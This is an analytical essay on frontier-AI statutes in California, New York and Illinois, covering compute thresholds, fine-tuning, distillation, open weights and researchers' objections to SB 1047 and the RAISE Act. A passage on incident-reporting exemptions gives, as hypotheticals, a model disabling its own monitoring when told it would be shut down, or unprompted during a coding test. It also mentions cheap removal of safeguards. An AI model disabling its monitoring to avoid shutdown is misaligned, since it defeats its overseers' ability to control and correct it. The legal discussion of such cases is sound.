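The revenue test can place heavier duties on a university that gives a model away than on a company that trains an identical one for profit. Suppose a private Californian university with $5 billion in annual revenue trains a language model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and intends to give it away. It has never sold an AI product. But the definition of a large frontier developer refers to annual gross revenues without specifying their source, so tuition fees and payments to the university's hospital could take it past the $500 million threshold. The university would then have to publish and follow a frontier AI framework and could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A for-profit start-up with $80 million in revenue that trained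 the same model would have to produce only the basic transparency report and incident reports.

The university might argue that some gifts and research grants are not "gross revenues", which SB 53 does not define. The argument probably would not help a university of this size, since fees and hospital income alone may exceed the limit.

The same mismatch can arise across state lines. If Columbia trained the model and posted its weights, New York would exempt the university, but people in California could still download the model. Crowell & Moring reads the three laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. On that reading, Columbia would have no duties under New York's law but all the duties under California's. New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, while California's has no such clause. A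 court might still find that California's law reaches too far into activity in other states, but the law has no academic exemption.

All of this is hypothetical while one training run costs more than $100 million, but it would become a practical question if a donor, a government program or a company gave a university enough computing time for one. The statutes count the operations a developer uses, whether donated or purchased.

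### Access for research, and tests that provoke deception

Much more often, a company trains a frontier model and lets outside scientists study it before release. Two provisions make this easier.

The definition of "deploy" excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model, so a company can send unreleased weights to a university team for testing without first publishing a transparency report. Illinois adds "researching" to these purposes. This could matter for a team that wants to study how the model stores facts, not measure its abilities or risks. Giving that team access clearly falls within the Illinois exception, while in California and New York the company would have to argue that the work is a form of evaluation or contributes to development.

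If the company is wrong about that, it will have to publish a transparency report earlier than it intended. A cautious legal department at a large developer might therefore delay access until the report's risk summaries are ready. California and New York could remove the doubt by adding the word "researching".

The exception depends on the primary purpose of the access. A company that posts weights on a public website would struggle to show that its primary purpose was evaluation, even if it described the release as a contribution to science. A licence that favors research probably would not change this. xAI allows free use of Grok 2 for research and non-commercial projects, as The Decoder reports, but anyone can download it. Releasing a frontier model on such terms would almost certainly count as deployment.

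The other provision exempts deception from incident reporting if researchers designed a test to provoke it. For example, a company's scientists would not have to report that a model disabled its own monitoring after they told it, as a test, that they would shut it down.

The exception covers only tests designed to provoke deception. If a model disables its monitoring during an ordinary programming test, the company must decide whether the event shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and, if it does, report it. This limit seems right, because unprompted deception is better evidence of how a model will behave in use, but it leaves some room for dispute about tests with several purposes.

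Outside researchers have no duty to report incidents in either situation. A doctoral student who gets an open-weight model to ignore its safeguards can publish the method without telling any state. Other laws or the model's licence may still limit what the student can do.

### Does fine-tuning make a laboratory a frontier developer?

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and releases the weights. A university laboratory downloads them, fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens of medical text and posts the new version. If the model has 104 billion active parameters, as K3 does, the fine-tuning takes about 6 × 10^20 operations. On the assumptions above, that is about 440 GPU-hours and costs less than $1,000.

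All three statutes add the compute used for fine-tuning to that of the original training run. The laboratory's version therefore took more than 2 × 10^26 operations to train and is itself a frontier model. The laboratory may still not be a frontier developer, because the statutes define that term separately.

In California, a frontier developer must have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The laboratory has used 6 × 10^20 operations, and the company used the rest, so on the natural reading the laboratory is not a frontier developer. New York's definition contains the same words.

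A lawyer could argue instead that the laboratory inherits the company's 2 × 10^26 operations when it modifies the model, because the definition refers to the "technical specifications" for a frontier model, and those include the original training run. But courts generally avoid interpretations that make part of a statute redundant, and this one would make the words about what "the person has used" almost redundant. If the original developer's compute counted as the laboratory's own, anyone who trained a frontier model in any way would qualify, and the legislature could have stopped after the words "a frontier model".

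Illinois defines a frontier developer differently, as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for one. The most natural reading is still that the person doing the training must use that much compute. But the definition lacks the phrase "the person has used", so a court could more easily count the original training run toward the specifications. The laboratory is probably outside the Illinois definition too, though less clearly than in California or New York.

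Law firms' published advice offers some indirect support for the narrow reading. Crowell & Moring describe a frontier developer in Illinois as "anyone who trains" a frontier model, which could include the laboratory if taken literally, but their practical advice is for organizations that are themselves approaching 10^26 operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* notes that California's threshold "includes fine tuning". The firm advises clients to check whether their own "training or fine-tuning investments" exceed New York's thresholds, although that advice refers to the first version of the RAISE Act. Neither firm discusses a laboratory that lightly modifies someone else's frontier model, and no court appears to have ruled on the question.

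The consequences depend on the laboratory's parent institution. If a small non-profit counted as a frontier developer, it would have to produce a short transparency report and report critical safety incidents. But a university with more than $500 million in revenue would become a large frontier developer after spending less than $1,000. In California, for example, it would need a frontier AI framework for a model it had barely changed. A legislature probably did not intend that, which is another reason for the narrow reading. Legislatures could settle the matter by adding a sentence stating that only a person's own compute counts towards developer status.

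The narrow reading also leaves a gap in coverage. Suppose a company trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold, and an unrelated company downloads it and adds 2 × 10^25 operations of further training. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which makes the result a frontier model. But neither company used 10^26 operations, so in California and New York the model would have no frontier developer and nobody would have to file a report.

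Companies could in theory exploit this by dividing the work between subsidiaries, because the statutes combine affiliates' revenue but do not mention combining their compute. New York and Illinois partly address this by defining "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so partners who planned the work together could count as one developer. The same words could apply to volunteers who pool their computers to train an open model, but this would have an effect only if they contributed about 70 million H100 GPU-hours in total.

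### Distilled models

A laboratory can also build on a large model without changing its weights. In distillation, developers train a smaller model on the larger model's outputs, which gives the smaller model some of the same abilities at much lower cost.

According to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' alerts, the first version of the RAISE Act would have counted some of these smaller models as frontier models if their developer had distilled them from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. At $2 per GPU-hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, so the clause would have covered models made with about 28 times less compute than the general threshold. That version applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, so it still would not have covered a university group that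 distilled a single model.

According to MultiState, New York's final law leaves distilled models out of its definition. The definitions in California and Illinois do not mention them either. In all three states, a distilled model meets the definition only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations. The compute used to train the larger model it was distilled from does not appear to count, because the developer trained a new model rather than modifying the old one.

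This could matter especially for Chinese open-weight models. White House officials have accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, and Moonshot had not publicly responded when Digital Trends covered the release in *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. If the accusation is true and Moonshot met the spending tests, the first version of the RAISE Act might have covered K3 as a distilled model. Under the final law, distillation does not affect K3's status.

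Leaving distilled models out of the laws helps researchers, who often distill large models into versions they can afford to run. It also means a distilled model can have dangerous abilities close to those of a frontier model without being covered. Training compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, and it is less reliable for distilled models.

### Releasing the weights

Because posting weights counts as deployment, a developer that posts the weights of a new frontier model must publish a transparency report by the same day. This duty applies only to new models and substantially modified versions of existing ones, so it may not cover the release of an older model. xAI introduced Grok 3 in February 2025, before any of the laws was in force. If it now released the original weights unchanged, it could reasonably argue that the model was neither new nor substantially modified and so required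 no new report. The argument would be weaker if xAI first retrained the model or removed some of its safeguards. Crowell & Moring point out that the Illinois act does not define "substantial" modification.

The reporting duties do not pass to people who download the model, because the statutes impose them on frontier developers. A website that hosts a copy of the weights, or a university that runs the model for its students, has not trained a frontier model, even though it deploys one in the ordinary sense by making it available to others. The laboratory with the medical version also has no reporting duties if the narrow reading of "frontier developer" is right.

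The original developer keeps some responsibility for what happens later, since it must report critical safety incidents involving its frontier models. If a criminal group modifies a downloaded copy and uses it in an attack that kills 60 people, the developer cannot see what the group did to the model and may learn of the attack only from the news. Governor Hochul wrote in her signing memo for the RAISE Act, reproduced by Davis Wright Tremaine, that when an unaffiliated third party has modified the model, the developer's report "may describe limitations on the frontier developer's knowledge".

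The reporting deadlines start only when the developer discovers the incident or learns enough about it. The rules don't require a developer to monitor every copy of its weights, which would be impossible. It must report what it learns, which it can do without restricting who downloads the model.

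## Why did many researchers oppose SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act?

Researchers who opposed SB 1047 feared mainly that it would stop companies from releasing the weights of their largest models, which academics need for their work. The clause they attacked most often, the "kill switch", no longer applied to released weights by the time the legislature passed the bill. But developers could still be sued for releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and this could well have discouraged some open releases. The first version of New York's RAISE Act had a similar rule, but none of the enacted laws has one.

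Researchers were divided. At Berkeley, for example, professors and doctoral students signed statements on both sides. Nobody appears to have surveyed the field, so the letters show that opposition was common but not what share of researchers opposed the bills.

### SB 1047 as the legislature passed it

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. At the $2 per GPU-hour used above, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, so a model that passed the compute threshold would usually have passed the cost threshold too.

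A fine-tuned version of someone else's covered model counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. At the same price, that many operations cost about $42 million. A company that spent $20 million on fine-tuning would therefore have met the cost test but not the compute test, and the original developer would have remained the only developer under the bill's definition.

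Before training began, the developer had to:

- protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification;
- be able to carry out a "full shutdown";
- write and follow a safety protocol, and publish it with redactions.

The protocol had to explain how the developer would test whether the model, or a modified version of it, posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a human did it, and other harms of comparable severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

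The developer had a second set of duties to meet before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. It had to test the model and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and to ensure that actions taken by the model could be traced to it. The developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer judged that risk itself and did not need official approval for a release, but a court might later decide that it had judged wrongly.

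The bill also required annual independent audits from 2026, a yearly compliance statement signed by a senior officer, and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. It required operators of very large computing clusters to check the identity and purpose of customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model.

Only the attorney general could enforce these duties on developers. The maximum civil penalty was 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $14 million and $42 million for a $140 million run. Those penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also seek court orders and damages, including punitive damages.

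### Which draft the critics had read

Most of the well-known letters opposing SB 1047 predate the bill's final text. The AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and universities that promotes open AI development, objected in May 2024. The think tank R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* concerns a similarly early draft. Both criticized a "limited duty exemption" that freed a developer from most duties if it could establish before training that the model would have no hazardous capability. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* argued that almost no model could qualify, because a model counted as hazardous even if the danger appeared only after outside experts had modified it. An Assembly committee later proposed dropping the exemption, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and the final text omits it.

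The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li published another objection on 6 August. Representative Zoe Lofgren objected in a letter to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, on 7 August, and three organizations that support open-source AI objected in writing on 8 August. A statement by University of California researchers dates from about the same time.

Wiener then amended the bill on 15 August. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) lists the main changes. The amendments replaced criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones, abolished a planned regulator called the Frontier Model Division, and introduced the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. They also replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". Accurate claims about the bill in a letter from early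 August may therefore not apply to the version that Newsom vetoed.

### Shutting down released weights

The AI Alliance read the May draft of SB 1047 as requiring developers to be able to shut down every copy of their models. A developer can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded, so it could meet such a requirement only by keeping the weights private. The Alliance asked how anyone could reconcile a shutdown switch with an open release.

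Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, added that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that might be deleted. Lofgren, then the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made a similar point about entrepreneurs in her letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). This part of the argument is weaker, because nobody can remotely delete an ordinary file of weights from a university's server. A student who had already downloaded a model would have had little to fear. The realistic danger was that the developer would not release the model at all.

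Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, told Lofgren that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession, for example after an open release. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and frequent critic of AI companies, gave Li the same answer in an open letter.

The text was less clear than either of them suggested. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which checked critics' claims against successive drafts, explains that a 20 June amendment had limited the shutdown duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer". Derivatives included unmodified copies. But the June text also applied the duty to "a covered model" without that limit, so Li's reading was at least arguable when she published it. The August amendments applied the same limit to covered models. After that, the shutdown clause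 no longer gave developers a reason to withhold weights.

In *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, Brooks (2024) objected to two related clauses that survived the amendments. Brooks was head of public policy at Stability AI, which releases open image models. He opposed the duty to protect models against misuse and unsafe modification, arguing that the whole point of an open release is to let others modify the model. He also opposed the duty to make a model's actions traceable, since a developer can't monitor what people do with copies on their own machines.

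The bill required only "reasonable" protections, and traceability only "to the extent reasonably possible". A court might have accepted that developers can do very little once the weights are public, or it might equally have decided that a developer who made tracing impossible by publishing the weights had not taken reasonable care. Brooks was right that the bill did not settle this, but his claim that it required "the impossible" goes too far.

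### Liability for other people's modifications

Li wrote that if someone misused a model, the bill would hold both that person and the original developer liable. Lofgren predicted that developers would stop releasing open models in response. She pointed out that Meta had recently withheld an advanced model from Europe because of European rules.

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and posts the weights. Criminals remove the model's safeguards and use it in an attack on the power grid that causes $600 million in damage. Brookings says people could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

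According to Russell, Yu and colleagues (2024) in *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, the company would have been liable only if four conditions were met. The harm had to be of a listed kind and size, the model had to exceed the thresholds, the attackers had to be unable to do the same with a search engine or a weaker model, and the company had to have failed to take reasonable care. In this example, the last two conditions would decide the case. If the company had tested a version without safeguards and found that it gave attackers little help, it would have had a good defence. If it had tested only the version with safeguards, its defence would have been much weaker, because the bill expressly required the safety protocol to deal with later modifications.

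Li's summary leaves out the need to prove fault. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) stressed in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that the bill did not impose strict liability, meaning liability without fault. Marcus likewise answered that developers only had to take reasonable precautions against a few very serious harms, not predict every use of a model.

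The August amendments met part of the objection. A second company whose fine-tuning of a model exceeded both thresholds became a developer with its own duties. *Guide to SB 1047*, a supporter's summary by the blogger thezvi, explains that the original developer stayed responsible for fine-tuning below those thresholds. But removing a model's safeguards costs a few dollars, not millions. The change therefore helped open developers when a wealthy company had rebuilt their model, but did nothing about the cheap misuse that worried them most.

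This clause was also oddly drafted. The bill defined a fine-tuned "derivative" as a copy fine-tuned with at most 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Taken literally, this meant that a copy altered for $2.50 was not a derivative. Legislators almost certainly did not intend this, and a court might have corrected it. Even on the literal reading, the developer had to consider modifications when it tested the original model.

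A developer could not have solved the problem with its licence, because the bill would have voided any contract term that shifted liability to people in exchange for letting them use a model.

Liability could rationally lead a company to hold back a model that it believed to be safe. A company that gives away a model receives only a small part of the benefit to scientists and other users, but it would pay all the costs of defending a lawsuit, even one it won. Russell, Yu and colleagues therefore went too far when they argued that a responsible developer had no reason to worry, because liability could only stop a release if the company thought the risk of catastrophe was too high.

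Their argument was stronger when they wrote that somebody has to bear the cost of a disaster, and that it should not be the victims. Exempting open developers from liability encourages them to ignore risks to other people, but making them liable may discourage them from giving away something valuable. Which effect would have been larger depends on how often large open models enable harm that would not otherwise have been possible, and nobody in the debate had good figures for that.

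Brookings notes that developers already have a duty of reasonable care under tort law, the ordinary law of compensation for injury, so the bill affected open release only where it went beyond that duty. It did so by letting the attorney general seek large new penalties and by requiring developers to produce test records that could become evidence against them.

### Losing the models that academics study

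Li warned that the bill would be a "death knell" for academic AI, because students and researchers depend on open-weight models that companies release. The University of California researchers made the same case, objecting to chilling effects on the release of open models and calling the bill's near-term exceptions for such models insufficient. According to CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, which also opposed the bill, faculty, postdocs and graduate students from seven of the university's campuses signed the statement, as did postdocs and students from Stanford and the University of Southern California.

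R Street and its co-signers said that open models had been essential to research on AI safety and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. If the best models were available only through an interface, a bill meant to improve safety could hold back some of the research needed for that.

Supporters often replied that the bill did not apply to academics. Marcus pointed out that companies able to spend $100 million on a training run are hardly "little tech", and Bengio, Hinton and colleagues also emphasized that threshold. The reply is correct but incomplete. Li accepted that academic models fell below the threshold, but argued that they would exceed it if governments invested as much in public research as she wanted.

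But the coverage threshold is a reply only to the claim that the bill would regulate universities. The signers mainly worried that it would regulate Meta, and that Meta would then stop publishing model weights. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues did not discuss open models.

Many of Russell, Yu and their colleagues worked with open models every day and agreed that such models make some kinds of research easier. The group accepted that the bill might make developers "think more carefully" before a release, and thought this would be good. They wrote that scientists in other fields sometimes conclude that a piece of research is too dangerous to pursue, and that the same might become true of some AI models.

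Both groups of academics expected liability to hold back some open releases. The supporters thought it would mostly hold back dangerous ones, while the opponents thought it would also hold back useful ones, in exchange for protection against dangers they called "hypothetical". They disagreed about how dangerous future open models will be, which a closer reading of the bill can't settle.

Neither side expected an immediate loss of open models. The AI Alliance acknowledged that no open model had reached 10^26 operations. R Street's letter conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but predicted that open models near the frontier would gradually be phased out. There is probably still no open-weight model above 10^26 operations, so SB 1047 would probably not have applied to any that researchers have downloaded since. The "death knell" warning was an exaggeration, at least for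 the first few years, though the bill might still have deterred a company from releasing a larger model.

### Vague standards and cautious lawyers

SB 1047 relied on words such as "reasonable", "appropriate" and "unreasonable". In early August, the draft still required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. It said this did "not mean full certainty or practical certainty", but not what it did mean. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organizations that develop or distribute open software and models, asked the legislature to define the term. They compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker can't promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note.

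Lofgren argued that the underlying science was not ready. No standard tests could show with confidence whether a model would enable a critical harm, so developers could not know which tests would satisfy a court. The University of California statement similarly described forecasting AI risks and assessing models' capabilities as "unscientific".

Wiener answered that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, had just published detailed draft guidance. If legislators waited until standards were completely clear, he wrote, they would never legislate. Russell, Yu and colleagues saw the flexible wording as a strength because it let the required precautions change as the science improved. They also pointed out that at a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading companies had already promised to assess severe risks and set limits on them,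 which suggests that the companies thought some useful assessment was possible.

The change to "reasonable care" partly addressed this objection. Brookings noted that courts have applied that standard for hundreds of years, and thought the change would probably lead to less rigorous safety work but more legal certainty. Courts can use precedents about cars and medicines to reason about care, but those precedents do not establish how many times a developer should try to break a model's safeguards before posting its weights. Brooks predicted that few if any developers would release open models, because a jury would decide such questions only at trial.

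The final bill did offer some guidance. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care was to consider:

- the quality of its safety protocol;
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol;
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks.

The comparison with other developers might have put open releases at a disadvantage. A company that offers a model only through an interface can watch for suspicious requests and close a user's account, but a company that posts the weights can't do either. If most developers of the largest models kept them closed, an open developer's protocol could have looked inferior simply because the model was open. The bill didn't require a court to reach that conclusion, but a cautious lawyer would have considered the possibility.

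Critics also objected that developers could go to prison. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, promoted the idea that they might be jailed for failing to foresee misuse. SB 1047 did contain a perjury provision, but Brookings explains that perjury in California requires knowingly stating something false, so an honest mistake would not have qualified. The August amendments removed the provision.

A more important change limited what the attorney general could do before any harm occurred. Brookings describes it as a rule that the state could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already happened, but the final text is slightly less restrictive. It attaches that sort of condition to civil penalties but lists court orders separately, without the condition. thezvi also reads it as allowing an injunction against a careless developer before any harm. An injunction could in principle have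 stopped a company from posting a model's weights, which would have mattered more to a researcher waiting for that model than the size of the fines.

### Changing thresholds

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face feared that start-ups and universities would pass a fixed compute threshold as computing power became cheaper. The final bill largely met this concern. It required a state agency to update the compute figures every year after hearing from academics and the open-source community, and it kept the $100 million cost test in the statute, adjusted for inflation. A university that could one day perform 10^26 operations for $20 million would therefore have remained outside the bill.

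R Street's letter pointed out that the cost test could treat identical models differently. A company that spent $140 million on a training run at $2 per GPU-hour would have had a covered model. If the price then fell to $1.20, a competitor could train an identical model for $84 million and have no duties. The first company would have stayed regulated indefinitely because it had trained its model earlier. The amendments did not change this.

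Many opponents still objected to the problems that remained. On 30 August, after the bill had passed, Mozilla (2024) still warned of serious harm to open-source development. The AI Alliance said in a later statement that its concerns from May remained. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, led by Lofgren, asked Newsom to veto the bill, according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*.

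### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as large ones or more so, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He did not give any of the researchers' arguments about open models as a reason for his veto.

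He also thought the bill gave too little weight to how people use AI. Its strict standards applied to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not the system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

In his veto message, Newsom does not mention open-source software, open weights, academic access to models or the publication of research. He praises California's research institutions and "intellectual freedom", but only to explain why the state leads in AI. He also warns that the bill might curtail innovation. Readers could take that to include open research, but he doesn't say so.

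Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 conflict with the researchers' case in one respect. Critics wanted the bill to cover fewer open models, while Newsom worried that it left out small models, which are the ones universities can afford to train. He also rejected the view that there was no problem to solve or that California should leave the matter to Congress. The veto is not evidence that he accepted the argument about open research, although his advisers or the academic letters may have influenced him privately, and he soon afterwards had Li help advise the state.

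### The first RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. It required large developers to write safety plans and report incidents, and it forbade them to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Open developers faced the same difficulty with this ban as with the one in SB 1047. Before posting weights, a company would have had to judge what strangers might do with the model after removing its safeguards, and a court might later have disagreed.

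Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that legislators used a threshold of $100 million in computing costs to define a large developer because most AI developers did not yet have much revenue. The first version of the bill would have applied all its duties, including the release ban, to a start-up with $80 million in revenue that spent $140 million on a training run. The enacted law applies only the basic duties to the same start-up. As with SB 1047, the plausible threat to academics was that companies would release fewer models.

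The AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and academic institutions, campaigned against the RAISE Act. Its members included Meta, IBM, Intel, Oracle and Hugging Face (*Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill*, The Verge, 2025). Field reported in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (The Verge, 23 December 2025) that the group had spent about $17,000 to $25,000 on advertisements in the previous month. These may have reached more than two million people, according to Meta's public ad library.

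The universities' part in the campaign shows that opposition extended beyond companies, but it is poor evidence of what researchers thought. A university can belong to an alliance for many reasons, and its computer scientists may not have supported the advertisements or even heard of them. Individual academics did not sign their names to the campaign's argument, as they did with the University of California statement.

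The advertisements also probably did not change the law. Governor Hochul had reportedly proposed an almost complete rewrite by 12 December, while the advertisements were still running. Large companies were spending far more on lobbying. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their spending on bills such as the RAISE Act, and the San Francisco Public Press described a multimillion-dollar campaign on both coasts.

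The text Hochul signed on 19 December did not yet contain the changes she had negotiated, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* points out. The March 2026 amendment removed the release ban, replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, and narrowed incident reporting. The San Francisco Public Press complained that the narrower reporting turned an early warning system into a record of disasters that had already happened. That is mostly right, although developers must still report some deceptive model behavior before anyone is hurt.

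### Which contested provisions survive

Few of the provisions that alarmed researchers in 2024 and 2025 are law today. The clearest exception is the independent audit, which only Illinois requires. California's legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill.

| Contested provision | Where it appeared | Does it survive in an enacted law? |
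|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut down models the developer controls | SB 1047 | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | SB 1047; first RAISE Act | No, but large developers must follow any limits on release in their own frameworks |
| Statutory duty of reasonable care to prevent critical harm | SB 1047 | No; ordinary tort law still applies |
| Responsibility for harm after others modify a model cheaply | SB 1047 | No, but the developer must report critical safety incidents it learns about |
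| Duty to make a model's actions traceable | SB 1047 | No |
| Separate threshold for fine-tuned models (3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million) | SB 1047 | No; all three laws add fine-tuning compute to the model's total |
| Special rule for distilled models | First RAISE Act | No |
| $100 million spending test | SB 1047 (per model); first RAISE Act (in total) | No; a $500 million revenue test decides who has the heavier duties |
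| Written safety protocol | SB 1047; first RAISE Act | Partly; large developers must publish a framework, but they choose its standards |
| Annual independent audit | SB 1047 | Only in Illinois, from 2028 |
| Incident reports before any harm occurs | SB 1047; first RAISE Act | Only for certain deceptive behavior by a model |
| Customer checks by operators of large computing clusters | SB 1047 | No |

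## Could the enacted laws still discourage research or publication?

The enacted laws could still discourage some research, although nobody appears to have documented a paper or model that a developer withheld because of them. This could plausibly happen in five ways. Company lawyers may fear liability for what their scientists write, and a company may promise less because its framework is binding. Compliance costs may burden developers with little revenue, the thresholds may cover more developers over time, and the states' rules may diverge. The legal provisions behind these arguments are documented, but their effects on research are so far conjecture. By contrast, California's AI Transparency Act, which deals with labelling AI-generated content, conflicts directly with open-source licences.

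### Liability for misleading statements

The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk could apply to research papers. If it does, a company's lawyers have a reason to advise against publishing, because a paper that turns out to be wrong may bring an investigation and the laws don't require the company to publish research papers.

A company's lawyers have most reason to worry about a paper that contradicts something the company has already published. Suppose a large developer's transparency report concludes that its model gives a novice little help in making a dangerous virus. Three months later, the company's scientists find a way of questioning the model that gets much better help, and they want to publish it. The earlier statement was lawful if the company made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but the paper would give the attorney general a reason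 to ask whether the original tests were good enough. A cautious lawyer might tell the scientists to wait or to leave out the figures.

This would mostly affect safety researchers at large developers and the outsiders who rely on them for findings about the largest models. It would affect university authors only indirectly, unless their university was itself a frontier developer.

However, silence would not protect the company for long. Once its scientists know about the better method, the company can't repeat its earlier reassurance in good faith, so the ban also gives lawyers a reason to correct the record. The expected penalty is also small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. If a lawyer put the chance of California's maximum penalty at 5%, the expected cost would be $50,000. The company would probably worry more about bad publicity and lawsuits under older fraud laws,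 and those risks existed before 2026.

This mechanism is conjecture, but one could test it by comparing papers on different subjects from the same companies. Competition gives a company reasons to withhold research on many subjects, whereas the ban covers only catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. If large developers published fewer papers on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control after January 2026, but as many as before on everything else, liability would be a plausible cause. A growing fear of helping attackers would be another, and telling the two apart would probably require testimony from staff about their companies' legal reviews.

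### Frameworks that bind the company

A large developer that breaks a promise in its own framework breaks the law, so it has a reason to make fewer promises. Supporters regard the binding effect as a strength. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability that the state can enforce. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the generally pro-free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules. It lists holding developers to their safety commitments among the benefits of mandatory transparency.

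A company that announced an ambitious test without being sure it could finish it used to risk only embarrassment. Now it risks a penalty, and SB 53 does little to stop it from promising less. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could say it does essentially nothing about the risks the law covers because it doesn't consider them important.

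Outside researchers could lose access to models as a result. A company that would once have promised a university team a month to test each new model might promise only to "consider" outside testing. If it then skipped the testing, the team would have no results to share.

Americans for Responsible Innovation also objects that a company can drop a commitment simply by publishing an updated policy. That may be bad for safety, but it is the best reply to the concern about a chilling effect, because a company has less reason to avoid making a promise it can withdraw. A company that withdraws a promise must still publish a justification, and it remains liable for anything it failed to do while the promise was in effect.

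California could also change the incentive by how it applies the law. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state still has to make. If the state pressed for more detail, vague frameworks would be harder to defend, but each added detail would also be another promise the state could enforce.

The laws as written give companies an incentive to promise less, but nobody has established how strong it is. One could look for signs of it in successive versions of a company's framework, such as numerical limits disappearing, "will" becoming "may", or outside tests becoming optional. But a company might make the same changes because a rival had done so, and its published justifications may not give the real reason.

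### Fixed costs for developers with little revenue

Some compliance costs hardly depend on a developer's size. Suppose preparing a transparency report and an incident-reporting procedure takes $200,000 of lawyers' and engineers' time. That is 0.25% of annual revenue for a start-up that brings in $80 million, and 0.01% for a company that brings in $2 billion. A non-profit that gives its models away may have no sales to cover the cost, and its donors may not want to pay for lawyers.

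Still, $200,000 is only about 0.14% of the $140 million that a training run at the threshold might cost, so an organization that can pay for the run can almost certainly afford the report.

Critics also tend to describe duties that small developers don't have. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns of a "compliance tax" of risk frameworks, audits and reporting duties on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. But a developer with revenue below $500 million doesn't need a framework or an audit. It also doesn't have to file summaries of its internal risk assessments. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, warns that these filings could become "bureaucratic sludge" if large developers must submit them every quarter even when nothing has changed. The concern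 is reasonable, although California lets a company propose another schedule.

Researchers at a university whose tuition fees and hospital income push its revenue past $500 million would have the strongest complaint. A different revenue test would solve their problem. Anthropic has proposed federal rules that would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeded $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A university with $5 billion in revenue, none of it from AI, could pay for a $140 million training run and meet neither test. The proposal would, however, cover a start-up with almost no revenue and a $1.5 billion AI research budget, while the state laws impose only their basic duties on such a company.

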